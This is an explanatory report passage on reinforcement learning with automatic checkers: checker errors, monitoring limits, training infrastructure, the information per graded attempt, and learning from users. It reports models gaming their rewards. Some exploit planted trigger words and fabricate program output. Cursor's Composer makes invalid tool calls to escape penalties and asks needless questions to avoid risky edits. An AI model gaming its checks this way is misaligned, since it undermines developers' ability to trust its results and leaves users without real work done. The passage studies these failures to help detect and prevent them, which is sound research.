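False positives planted in the checker were more damaging. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the models learned to give close answers. By about step 50, nearly all their wrong answers passed, and improvement stalled because almost every attempt earned the same reward.

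In other runs, the checker accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and mostly still did the arithmetic, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model learned to write Python-like code that it couldn't run and then make up the output. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, it gave −33.054.

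These results depended on how often the model produced the trigger early in training and how much higher an attempt with the trigger scored than the rest of its group. The checker's overall error rate at the start did not predict them, and total collapse occurred even when it initially accepted very few wrong answers. The model never exploited one planted word that earned the false reward only half the time.

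A small change to the earlier example shows how these results fit with the J threshold. Suppose that of 100 attempts, 30 are right, 68 are plainly wrong and 2 use a trick that always passes. The checker accepts all 30 right attempts and only 2 of the 70 wrong ones, so J is high, at 0.97. But each use of the trick has the same advantage as a right answer, and if the trick is easier to produce, it can spread faster. If every wrong attempt eventually uses it, the false-positive rate is 100% and J falls to zero, or below zero if the checker also rejects a few right answers. A single J measured before training can't predict this, because training changes which errors the checker encounters.

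Flaws in real checkers don't always lead to this outcome. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined false positives already present in a set of unit tests instead of planting new ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. Training on the original tests inflated the reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on other problems.

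### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers cannot, in general, detect a spreading trick from the training data without some further information about which answers are right.

Two training runs can have the same prompts, attempts and verdicts even if every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Because training uses only the checker's verdicts, both runs produce the same record. An alarm based on that record must therefore go off as often in the run with no wrong accepted answers as in the run with some. Logging the model's parameters and every update doesn't help. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record alone can guarantee to reduce wrong accepted answers without also reducing right ones.

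Monitoring can still be useful despite this result. An engineer who sees hard-coded test values in a program can recognize the cheat, but only because the engineer knows what the task was for. Software that searches logs for familiar tricks relies on the same kind of knowledge and could miss new ones.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers, using a person or system more reliable than the checker to determine whether they are right. Training then makes the wrong ones less probable, leaving out any part of that change that would slow the growth in the overall acceptance rate. Since every accepted answer is either right or wrong, right answers must then rise to match the fall in wrong ones. The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a right answer, which the audits of coding benchmarks show is often untrue.

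The method was tested on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. Training with audits of every accepted answer raised the share of right answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

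The researchers had made hacking unusually likely by teaching the model the trick from examples before reinforcement learning began. In a simpler simulation, correctness improved when hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, and declined throughout when they made up 50%. At 30% it improved and then declined, so a run that is going well can still turn bad.

Audits would bring back some of the grading that verifiable rewards were meant to avoid. If half of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had passed, checking a quarter of those would have required about 660,000 audits. A much smaller share might be enough, but Moya and colleagues did not test a share below a quarter.

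### Why larger tasks are harder to check

Answer matching can fairly be called "resistant to hacking" for mathematics problems with short, definite answers. Matchers accept few wrong answers. They more often reject right ones, which usually slows learning instead of corrupting it. This is consistent with R1-Zero's steady gains over 10,400 steps. The description fits unit tests less well. When an agent could read or change its own tests, the description fits only if the developer has blocked it from doing so.

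The advantage shrinks as tasks grow, partly because there is more to test. If a task has 50 separate requirements and the tests have a 98% chance of covering each one, the chance that they cover all of them is only 36%. Some requirements are also hard to express as a test. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests, and they all get the same pass-or-fail score even though some make better engineering trade-offs.

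A checker's small errors matter more when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model solves a hard task 10 times in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every right attempt and 2% of the wrong ones. The checker will reward 10 right attempts and about 20 wrong ones. Training can still favour right answers if those 20 were accepted for unrelated reasons, but if they all use the same trick, that trick starts out about twice as common as a real solution and earns the same reward.

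*From Accuracy to Robustness* found that rule-based matchers rejected more correct answers as the models being trained became stronger. Formal mathematics has the most exact checkers, but Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof checker Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. That statement may not match the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks found some statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

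OpenAI drew a similar lesson from SWE-bench Verified. For GDPval, an evaluation of professional work, it has experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". It is practical for an evaluation, but a training run may need millions of grades.

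## Episode length, waiting and parallel attempts

Larger tasks also take longer to run. Measurements of training systems show that long attempts leave expensive hardware idle and adding more hardware recovers only part of the lost time. Better engineering has roughly halved training time on coding tasks, but it can do little to speed up training on a task whose result arrives months later.

### One training step

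A training step involves four kinds of work. The model writes text, the environment carries out the model's actions, a grader scores each finished attempt, and the trainer updates the model. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ROLLART*, timed a coding agent built on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Each step had 128 attempts at SWE-bench tasks and ran on 32 GPUs, the processors that developers use to run and train models. The average step took 366 seconds:

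| Work | Share of the step | Approximate time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing text | 54% | 198 s |
| Updating the model | 23% | 84 s |
| Starting the environments | 15% | 55 s |
| Everything else | 8% | 29 s |

Grading took at most the remaining 8% of the step, so a faster checker would hardly have shortened it. In a similar run, four GPUs reserved for a language-model grader were busy only 7.4% of the time.

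These shares depend heavily on how long the attempts are. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Libra*, measured a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with 32 GPUs generating attempts and 16 updating the model. When attempts grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, generation time rose 95-fold, from 30 seconds to 2,850, while update time rose only 3.9-fold, from 135 seconds to 527. Generation therefore went from taking less than a quarter as long as updating to taking more than five times as long.

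Generating text is slow because a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Training and reading are faster because the text already exists, so many tokens can be processed at once. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a stretch of a coding run in which the model read 97% of the tokens, mostly the results of its own commands. It wrote the other 3%, but that took 74% of the time.

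Adding GPUs therefore gives a less than proportional speedup. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench with 8 GPUs for the updates and 32 for the attempts, and the attempts still took 81.8% of the time. Going from 16 GPUs to 24 shortened the attempt phase by only 10.3%, and going from 24 to 32 saved a further 8.9% of the 16-GPU time.

They also estimated that with unlimited GPUs, and each copy of the model working on a single attempt, the attempts would still take 216 seconds, the average length of an attempt, compared with 164 for the update. This is optimistic, because a batch usually has to wait for its slowest attempt. Extra GPUs let a developer run more attempts at once but don't make each one much shorter.

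### Why one slow attempt delays the rest

In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the trainer waits for every attempt in a batch to finish before it updates the model. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HEDDLE*, describe the time a batch takes with a formula that simplifies to

T = max (Q + N × t + E)

where Q is the time an attempt spends queuing for a GPU, N is the number of tokens the model writes, t is the time per token, and E is the time spent running tools. The maximum is over all the attempts, so only the slowest one counts. Suppose 127 attempts take 100 seconds and one takes 400. The update can't begin until 400 seconds have passed. If every attempt has an equal share of the hardware, about three-quarters of the capacity sits idle over that period.

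Real batches are often this uneven. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3 coding agents on programming-contest problems, the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median one. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that three-quarters of attempts at a simple grid game and a text simulation of household tasks finished within the first 30% of the attempt phase. Chen and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model on repository repairs and found that the longest 10% of attempts accounted for over half the phase.

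A developer can't easily avoid this by choosing tasks of similar length, because much of the variation arises during the attempt. Chen and colleagues give two examples from Django, a web-programming project. One attempt needed 8 tool calls and 7,363 tokens. In the other, some commands failed, and the model kept trying to diagnose the problem until it had made 46 calls and reached the limit of 40,960 tokens. Even two attempts at the same task can differ this much if one passes its first test and the other does not.

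The balance between generation and training time can also shift during a run. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the average attempt grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens as the model learned, and generation gradually became slower than training. A division of GPUs between the two that worked well early on might therefore leave many of them idle later.

### Starting and running the environments

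A coding agent needs a fresh environment, with its own copy of the software project, for every attempt. Starting hundreds of environments at once can overload the network and the disks. In the *ROLLART* tests, steps averaged 513 seconds instead of 366 when some environments failed to start properly, and start-up took 78% of the attempt phase. Such failures occurred in about one in ten production steps. The researchers later stored copies of the required files closer to the machines, and more than 99.99% of environments then started successfully.

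*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) measures the time that environments add on top of the model's own work. Its July 2026 tests compared four ways of hosting the same coding workload: a single container (an isolated package of software), a hosted sandbox, a managed cluster of containers and a cloud virtual machine. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110 for a minimal task, but when the task included copying a project, applying a patch and running tests, the slowest start took about 1.9 times as long as the fastest.

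An attempt with 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 on the slowest, excluding the time spent on the model's writing and the grader's scoring. Over a million attempts, the difference adds up to 5,316 hours of machine time. All five researchers work at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, and a hosted sandbox had the fastest start-up.

The 5,316 hours are on ordinary servers and would cost about $1,060 at the $0.20 an hour assumed earlier for running unit tests. Generating a million attempts at $7.50 each would cost $7.5 million, so slow environments matter mainly when they leave GPUs idle.

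### What engineers have recovered

The most effective remedy for the waiting is asynchronous training, in which some GPUs keep generating attempts while others update the model. The trainer uses whichever attempts are ready, even if a slightly older version of the model produced them. A limit on how many updates old an attempt can be keeps the training data from becoming too outdated.

Redundant environments deal with slow attempts more directly. The developer starts more attempts than the update needs and cancels the rest once enough have finished. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *Part II*, their report on the training system ROLL Flash. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on coding tasks and an 8-billion-parameter model on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. The runs with redundancy started 153 attempts when they needed 128.

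| Training arrangement | Coding | Household tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Synchronous, with attempts advancing together turn by turn | 10.22 h | 13.37 h |
| Synchronous, with each attempt advancing at its own pace | 8.32 h | 8.44 h |
| The same, with redundant environments | 7.66 h | 7.85 h |
| Asynchronous | 6.09 h | 5.87 h |
| Asynchronous, with redundant environments | 5.65 h | 4.91 h |

Together the changes made training 1.8 times as fast on coding and 2.7 times as fast on household tasks. Redundancy contributed only 7% to 16% of extra time savings. In a simulation with about 70% more environments than necessary, redundancy had made a step more than five times as fast. Simulated delays are therefore a poor guide to practical gains.

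Cancelling the slowest attempts may also change what the model learns. Chen and colleagues found that failed attempts tended to be the long ones. If a system regularly cancels long attempts, the training data will contain too many successes and too many easy tasks. Lu and colleagues' timings can't show whether this happened.

Developers can also match each kind of work to suitable hardware. Reading long inputs requires computing power, while writing tokens one by one depends more on fast memory. *ROLLART* sent tasks with many turns to one type of GPU and tasks with long written answers to another. Steps ran 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as they did on the more powerful type alone, at about the same hardware cost. *ROLLART* also moved environments to ordinary processors and language-model grading to an on-demand service. In one mathematics test, moving the grading cut the attempt phase from 158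 seconds to 77 because it freed the grader's four GPUs for the model.

Training can also use the hardware that serves customers, which companies size for busy periods. *ROSE* describes a system that borrows idle serving GPUs for training attempts and returns them when customer demand rises. The system processed 1.3 to 3.3 times as much training data as systems with a fixed set of GPUs. Some of this gain came from having more hardware, though the company would already have paid for that hardware.

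None of this eliminated the waiting. *ROLLART* describes a week-long production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, which trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Alibaba's coding product Qoder. The run was asynchronous and used five GPUs to generate attempts for every one that updated the model. In every step, the longest response was more than five times the average length, and one attempt had over 40 times the average number of turns. The slowest step took an hour and a half. Waiting for attempts left the training GPUs idle for up to 62% of a step, and the paper estimates that eliminating this delay would have cut training time by 22%.

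DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks for R1 because evaluation took too long. Such tasks became practical at large scale in the later systems, so the delay was an engineering problem that developers could reduce. They could reduce it because attempts still ended within minutes or hours.

### What older weights cost

An attempt becomes less useful as the model changes, because the current model may no longer be likely to do what the older version did. Lu and colleagues found that this need not matter much. In one mathematics setup, allowing attempts to lag by one update made training 28% faster, and allowing two made it 64% faster. A longer lag brought no further speedup. In separate tests with limits of two and eight updates, accuracy was about the same as with synchronous training.

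Other experiments found that similar lags slowed training. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Over the first 400 steps, the model learned more slowly as the limit rose, and slowest at eight updates. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Lu and colleagues' result, because a model can learn more slowly at first and still reach similar accuracy. In the *ROLLART* tests, raising the limit from one update to two improved early progress, but the model reached its target score slightly later.

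Li and colleagues separated the lag that builds up while the model writes an attempt from the lag added while the finished attempt waits for the trainer. A developer can reduce the waiting by discarding surplus attempts, but discarding the oldest would remove many attempts at difficult problems, because those take longest to write. When choosing which attempts to discard, Li and colleagues therefore gave less weight to writing time if the text was still likely under the current model. With this rule, asynchronous training matched the accuracy of synchronous training on mathematics with 47.1% less GPU time.

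A long lag can make training collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied S, the number of updates between refreshes of the version that generates attempts, and the learning rate η, which controls the size of each update. For standard GRPO on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, training remained stable only while the product

S × η

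stayed below a roughly constant limit. If the refreshes come four times less often, each update has to be about a quarter of the size. The model can then take more steps between refreshes, but it can't safely travel much further. Reducing the learning rate without getting below the limit only postponed the collapse, so an encouraging reward curve was not proof that a run was stable.

Better algorithms can raise that limit. *GAC* (2026) reports that its method for stabilizing asynchronous updates reached 53.7% average accuracy with a lag of 16 updates, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. Other correction methods scored 4 to 5 points lower, and ordinary GRPO collapsed at a lag of 32. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a small model that refreshed its attempts only once every 128 updates scored 46.4% with the paper's own method and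 39.0% with GRPO. These tests used mathematics or other reasoning problems, and a method that works with old answers to fixed questions may do less well when the environment itself has changed.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept training synchronous in *WAR* because asynchronous systems use outdated attempts and fill their early batches with short ones. They made generation 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast by assigning work more carefully and by reusing text patterns from earlier attempts as guesses, which the model could check several tokens at a time.

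### Replayable as well as checkable

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that besides short waits and a reliable checker, a task has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that always resets to the same state. A coding task is grindable because every attempt can have its own identical copy of the repository.

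Patel's test case was computer use, in which a model operates websites and applications as a person would. The results are often easy to check, since a program can confirm that an order went through or that a tax form was submitted. Patel argued that progress had still been much slower than in mathematics and coding because a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout. The company would detect and block them.

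Identical starting states also matter for the training algorithm. GRPO compares attempts within a group and assumes that their results differ because of what the model did. On a live shopping site, one attempt might find the item in stock and the next might find it sold out, perhaps because an earlier attempt bought the last one. The algorithm would then reinforce the successful attempt's actions even if they were no better. A large enough group could average out some of this noise, but only if the site allowed that many attempts.

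Developers can copy the site instead, usually for about $20,000. Patel thought this was too laborious for every application, but expected computer use to improve greatly once coding models could build accurate copies themselves. He also conceded that the slow progress of computer use had other explanations. Pretraining data contains far less good visual material than text, and video fills the context window, the amount of material a model can process at once, much faster than text does.

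Those explanations are hard to separate from his. OpenAI had reportedly bought hundreds of website copies by January 2026. If computer use was still improving slowly five months later, a lack of copies can't be the whole explanation, unless hundreds weren't enough or too many of them were buggy.

Higher computer-use scores in late 2026 would not settle the matter either. Patel's account predicts a rise once good copies become plentiful, but more visual pretraining data or longer context windows could also cause one. Benchmarks also usually run on copies that testers can reset, so that every model gets the same tasks. A high score would therefore show that a model succeeds in the replayable conditions where Patel expects training to work, and would be weaker evidence of how it performs on live sites.

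To separate these explanations, developers could train one copy of a model on replayable sites and another on an equal number of attempts at live ones, then repeat both runs with page text in place of screenshots. If the main obstacle is visual data or context length, switching to text should help in both settings. If it is that live sites can't be replayed, the model trained on them should learn more slowly even from text.

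### Four updates a year

Copying a website makes a task replayable because the original responds almost immediately. A copy doesn't help when the result takes months. If a training step takes 10 minutes, from the start of the attempts to the end of the update, a developer can make 144 successive updates a day. If the reward depends on whether a customer is still using a product after 90 days, the developer can make only about four a year.

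Running more attempts in parallel doesn't change that number. Even a million attempts would all come from the same version of the model. They would give a more accurate estimate of which way to adjust it, but the developer would have to wait another 90 days to see how the adjusted model performed.

DeepSeek's 10,400 steps for R1-Zero give a sense of the difference:

| Time per step | Successive updates a year | Time for 10,400 updates |
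|---|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 52,560 | 72 days |
| 1.5 hours | 5,840 | 1.8 years |
| 1 day | 365 | 28 years |
| 90 days | 4 | About 2,560 years |

A model might need far fewer updates than R1-Zero, but even 400, as in some of the mathematics experiments above, would take almost a century at one every 90 days. The 90-day step is nearly 13,000 times as long as the 10-minute one, and almost all of it is spent waiting for the customer, which faster GPUs and redundant environments can't shorten.

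Asynchronous training partly gets around it. The developer could start a new batch every day and, after the first 90 days, receive results daily. This would allow 365 updates a year, but each would use attempts from a version of the model about 90 updates old. Ordinary GRPO collapsed at a lag of 32 in the *GAC* experiments. If Song and colleagues' rule held here, the developer could keep training stable with smaller updates, but the model would change little more during each 90-day wait than it would with a few larger ones.

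The developer could instead make many updates from each batch, using an algorithm that still works with old attempts. The *Gibbs-Gap* experiment updated its small model 8,000 times and collected new attempts only once every 128 updates, or about 63 times in all. At one collection every 90 days, the same schedule would take more than 15 years.

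## How much one graded attempt can teach

A long attempt means a long wait, and the checker usually returns only one grade at the end, so a million tokens of work may teach the model no more than a single pass or fail. This limit helps explain why developers choose tasks that a model already solves some of the time, but it is much less useful for predicting how much the model will improve.

### At most one bit

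In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A more predictable answer carries less. If a model passes a task with probability p, the grade for one attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a pass rate of 50%. At 2%, a pass would be a surprise worth 5.6 bits, but 98 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries only 0.03 bits. The average is 0.14 bits. It is the same at a pass rate of 98%, where nearly every attempt passes and the grade is again easy to predict.

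Pretraining supplies far more information, because the text gives the right answer at every token. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) compares the two. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token. Because a partly trained model can already predict much of what comes next, Ord estimates that each token gives it about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

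For reinforcement learning, he took 10,000 tokens as a typical attempt for reasoning models of o1's generation. For agents doing work that takes a person about an hour and a half, he guessed 1 million. The table extends his comparison to other lengths and to a 2% pass rate:

| Training signal | Bits per million tokens, 50% pass rate | Bits per million tokens, 2% pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grade after 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 141 |
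| Grade after 10,000 tokens | 100 | 14 |
| Grade after 100,000 tokens | 10 | 1.4 |
| Grade after 1,000,000 tokens | 1 | 0.14 |
| *Pretraining, at 3 bits per token* | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Even at the best pass rate, pretraining provides 30,000 times as much information per token as a 10,000-token attempt, and 3 million times as much as a million-token one. The gap per hour of GPU time is even wider, because generating a token takes longer than processing an existing one.

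### Groups without a success

GRPO can't use even all of this, because a group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing to the update. The chance that a group of N attempts includes at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)^N:

| Pass rate | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 27% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |

These odds help explain why some buyers of training tasks require at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts or, as Barber and Denain also heard, a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%. Counting successes is a rough test, since a buyer who required one success in 64 attempts would reject 27% of tasks with a true pass rate of 2% and accept 27% of those with a true rate of 0.5%.

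Tasks that a model always passes are just as useless to GRPO, and they become more common as the model improves. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with 8 attempts at each problem. Early on, the model failed every attempt at up to 95% of the problems. The share of attempts that contributed to an update never reached 60% and had fallen to about 20% by step 1,000, because by then the model solved many problems every time and still never solved some others.

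### Small errors over many steps

Longer tasks also tend to have lower pass rates. Suppose a task has a fixed number of steps, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and a single mistake ruins the attempt:

| Reliability per step | Pass rate, 100 steps | Pass rate, 1,000 steps | Chance of a pass in 64 attempts at 1,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 0.3% |
| 99.6% | 67% | 1.8% | 69% |
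| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | Nearly 100% |

A model that is 99% reliable at each step can learn from the 100-step task immediately. On the 1,000-step task, it would need about 23,000 attempts on average to pass once. Longer tasks give less information per token because each grade is more predictable and the model has to write more to get it. For this model, going from 100 steps to 1,000 cuts the bits per token by a factor of about 14,000.

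Real tasks usually leave more room for error than this. A coding agent that makes a typing error sees the test fail and corrects it, so only the mistakes it doesn't recover from should count. But the last row shows that a modest gain in reliability, from 99% to 99.9% per step, turns a 1,000-step task that was useless for training into a very good one.

### Getting more from each attempt

Making more attempts at each problem can help, but it soon takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 1%, Li and colleagues calculate that a group needs 100 attempts on average before it contains both a pass and a failure, and 229 for a 90% chance of having both. They kept the total number of attempts fixed and moved some from easy problems to hard ones, which sometimes received as many as 93. Average scores rose by 2 to 4 points, a gain they estimate would otherwise have taken about twice the compute. To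 allocate attempts this way, the developer needs a recent pass rate for each problem, which is easy to collect when a run goes through the same problems repeatedly.

Larger groups don't always help. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of different sizes. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 45.4% with 8 attempts per problem to 48.7% with 32, then fell to 45.1% with 64, even though going from 32 to 64 doubled the number of tokens used. The researchers attribute the fall to instability. They got better results by suggesting a different technique, such as "generating functions", for some of the attempts, without giving any part of the solution. They also trained the model to repeat the successful solutions without the hint. With 8 attempts per problem, this method reached 48.9% and used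 about a fifth of the tokens that ordinary GRPO needed for 48.7%.

Partial credit raises the maximum amount of information each grade can carry. A program graded on five tests can get any of six scores, from zero to five, for a maximum of about 2.6 bits. But the tests have to measure progress towards a full solution, or the model may just learn to pass the easy ones.

In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) show that a model trained with partial credit can still fail most problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Q, a terse language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. The reward rose with the share of five tests a program passed, with a bonus for passing all five. Training with GRPO increased the share of outputs that were valid Q from 3.1% to 89.1%, but the trained model solved only 5.0%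 of the test problems.

The researchers then added a curriculum. At the start of training, half of the prompts came with two solved examples, and this share fell steadily to zero. After training, the model solved 26.3% of the problems without examples. Examples had raised the untrained model's score only from zero to 0.4%, so the benefit must have built up during training. But with a different algorithm, the curriculum worsened results on two of five puzzle types, cutting accuracy on one from 8.7% to 1.7%. The method also needs a supply of solved examples. The Q problems and the puzzles were short, so these results are weak evidence that gradually removing examples could make a 1,000-step task learnable.

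A more common kind of curriculum orders tasks by difficulty. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a mix of tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it may start to solve some it never solved before. A developer might drop a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Such a curriculum requires tasks that share skills and increase in difficulty in small steps.

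Grading intermediate steps gives the model several signals per attempt. In a long coding job, a developer could write tests for each milestone. Steps in a mathematical argument are harder to grade, and DeepSeek had trouble even defining them. The model could also learn to exploit each additional grader.

A learned value estimate, such as the one from PPO's critic, removes the need for a separate check at each step. If a coding agent deletes a file it needs, the predicted final score should drop at that point, so the algorithm can penalise the deletion instead of every action in the attempt. But the critic also has to learn from final grades, and one trained only on failed attempts will predict failure everywhere. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) says, without citing experiments, that value estimates have done worse than GRPO-style methods for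 language models. It argues that a pretrained model is already so finely tuned that the critic's systematic errors do more harm than the noise the critic removes.

The remaining option is to start with a better model. Developers often do this through mid-training, an extra round of next-token training on text that resembles the target task, such as records of agents using tools. Mid-training raises the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins and supplies the missing knowledge at several bits per token instead of a fraction of a bit per attempt. It requires suitable text, which can be scarce for work that few people have recorded.

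### What the bits are worth

R1-Zero is the strongest evidence against reading too much into the bit count. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out that R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining would supply as much in 1.8 million tokens, roughly the length of a dozen novels, but nobody would expect another dozen novels to give a pretrained model R1-Zero's gains on AIME.

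Thinking Machines, an AI company, also tested a consequence of the argument. If reinforcement learning adds so little information, a model shouldn't need to change billions of parameters to absorb it. The company used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller number of new ones. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most about 320,000 bits. The model did as well with 3 million trainable parameters as it did when all its parameters were trained. This fits the theory but isn't a demanding test, because 3 million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits.

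In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while fine-tuning the same 13 parameters on written solutions reached only 83%. The 76% may understate what the model could already do, since another table in the paper lists 88.2% for the untrained model, a figure taken from a different team. The results on six harder mathematics benchmarks are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for training the whole model. Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, so much of the ability was probably there already.

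Morris and colleagues suggest that so few bits can be enough because, across many attempts, the features that lead to success keep coinciding with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant ones cancel out. A model that learns by copying a written solution lacks this signal, so it has to learn the author's wording along with the mathematics, which takes up capacity.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* uses similar reasoning in a direct reply to Ord. Its author at first accepted Ord's argument but couldn't reconcile it with how quickly models improve, sometimes within ten training steps. Most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas each grade concerns only success at the task. As evidence, the essay notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning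 gives the model a signal at every token. The comparison is not quite fair, because this kind of fine-tuning normally ignores failed attempts. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can also work much better than reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek found with R1's outputs.

The reply also assumes that the grade is correct. A bit from a checker that accepts a trick is just as concentrated.

Ord had anticipated some of this. In his essay, he cautions that the bit count is an upper limit on learning, and that knowing whether a task succeeded is more valuable than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. The two sides agree that reinforcement learning supplies too little information to teach a model everything from scratch. They disagree mainly about how much that matters once pretraining has taught the model most of what it knows.

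Evidence from large training runs doesn't settle how much one graded attempt can teach. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published benchmark results that reinforcement-learning compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute when the model answers. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on this kind of scaling is thin. Even if Ord's estimate is right, the small amount of information in each grade is only one possible cause.

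The argument explains the preference for short tasks much better than the preference for automatic checkers. A customer's decision to renew a contract or an editor's decision to accept an article carries at most one bit, just like a pass-or-fail check. A reward model or a detailed rubric can return many scores, so if the number of bits mattered most, developers should have favoured learned graders, especially for long tasks. StepFun gave up information when it dropped the middle mark from its rubric for research reports, and it did so to get a score that agreed better with experts.

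## Training on real-world outcomes and the question of transfer

A few groups have trained models on real-world outcomes, such as whether programmers kept the model's code or whether a predicted event happened. The models improved, mostly by modest amounts. These outcomes were available quickly, because users reacted within about an hour and most of the predicted events had already happened before training began. A developer who wants a model to run a company or win a lawsuit has neither advantage, and has to hope that skills learned on checkable tasks will transfer.

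### Learning from a product's users

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has trained two models on its users' behaviour. The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a system that handles over 400 million requests a day and treats each accepted or rejected suggestion as a grade. After this training, according to Jain, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but saw fewer they didn't want.

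Whether users accept a suggestion is easy to record but a poor measure of its usefulness. GitHub optimised the original version of its Copilot assistant for acceptance, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company began to optimise for other measures too, including how many accepted characters stayed in the code.

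Cursor's other model, Composer, is an agent that edits code over many steps. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. Cursor then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so nearly all the feedback in a cycle concerns the version that Cursor is updating.

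Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving each to different users. With the improved version, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error or the number of users, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is noise.

Cursor's software converts users' judgments into a numerical reward, and Composer learned to exploit that step. Cursor was discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative score. Later, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Its editing rate fell steeply until the team changed the reward.

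Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training, because users with real tasks will notice them. That helps only if the reward includes what users notice, or if the developer monitors something besides the reward. Cursor, for example, caught the drop in editing through separate monitoring.

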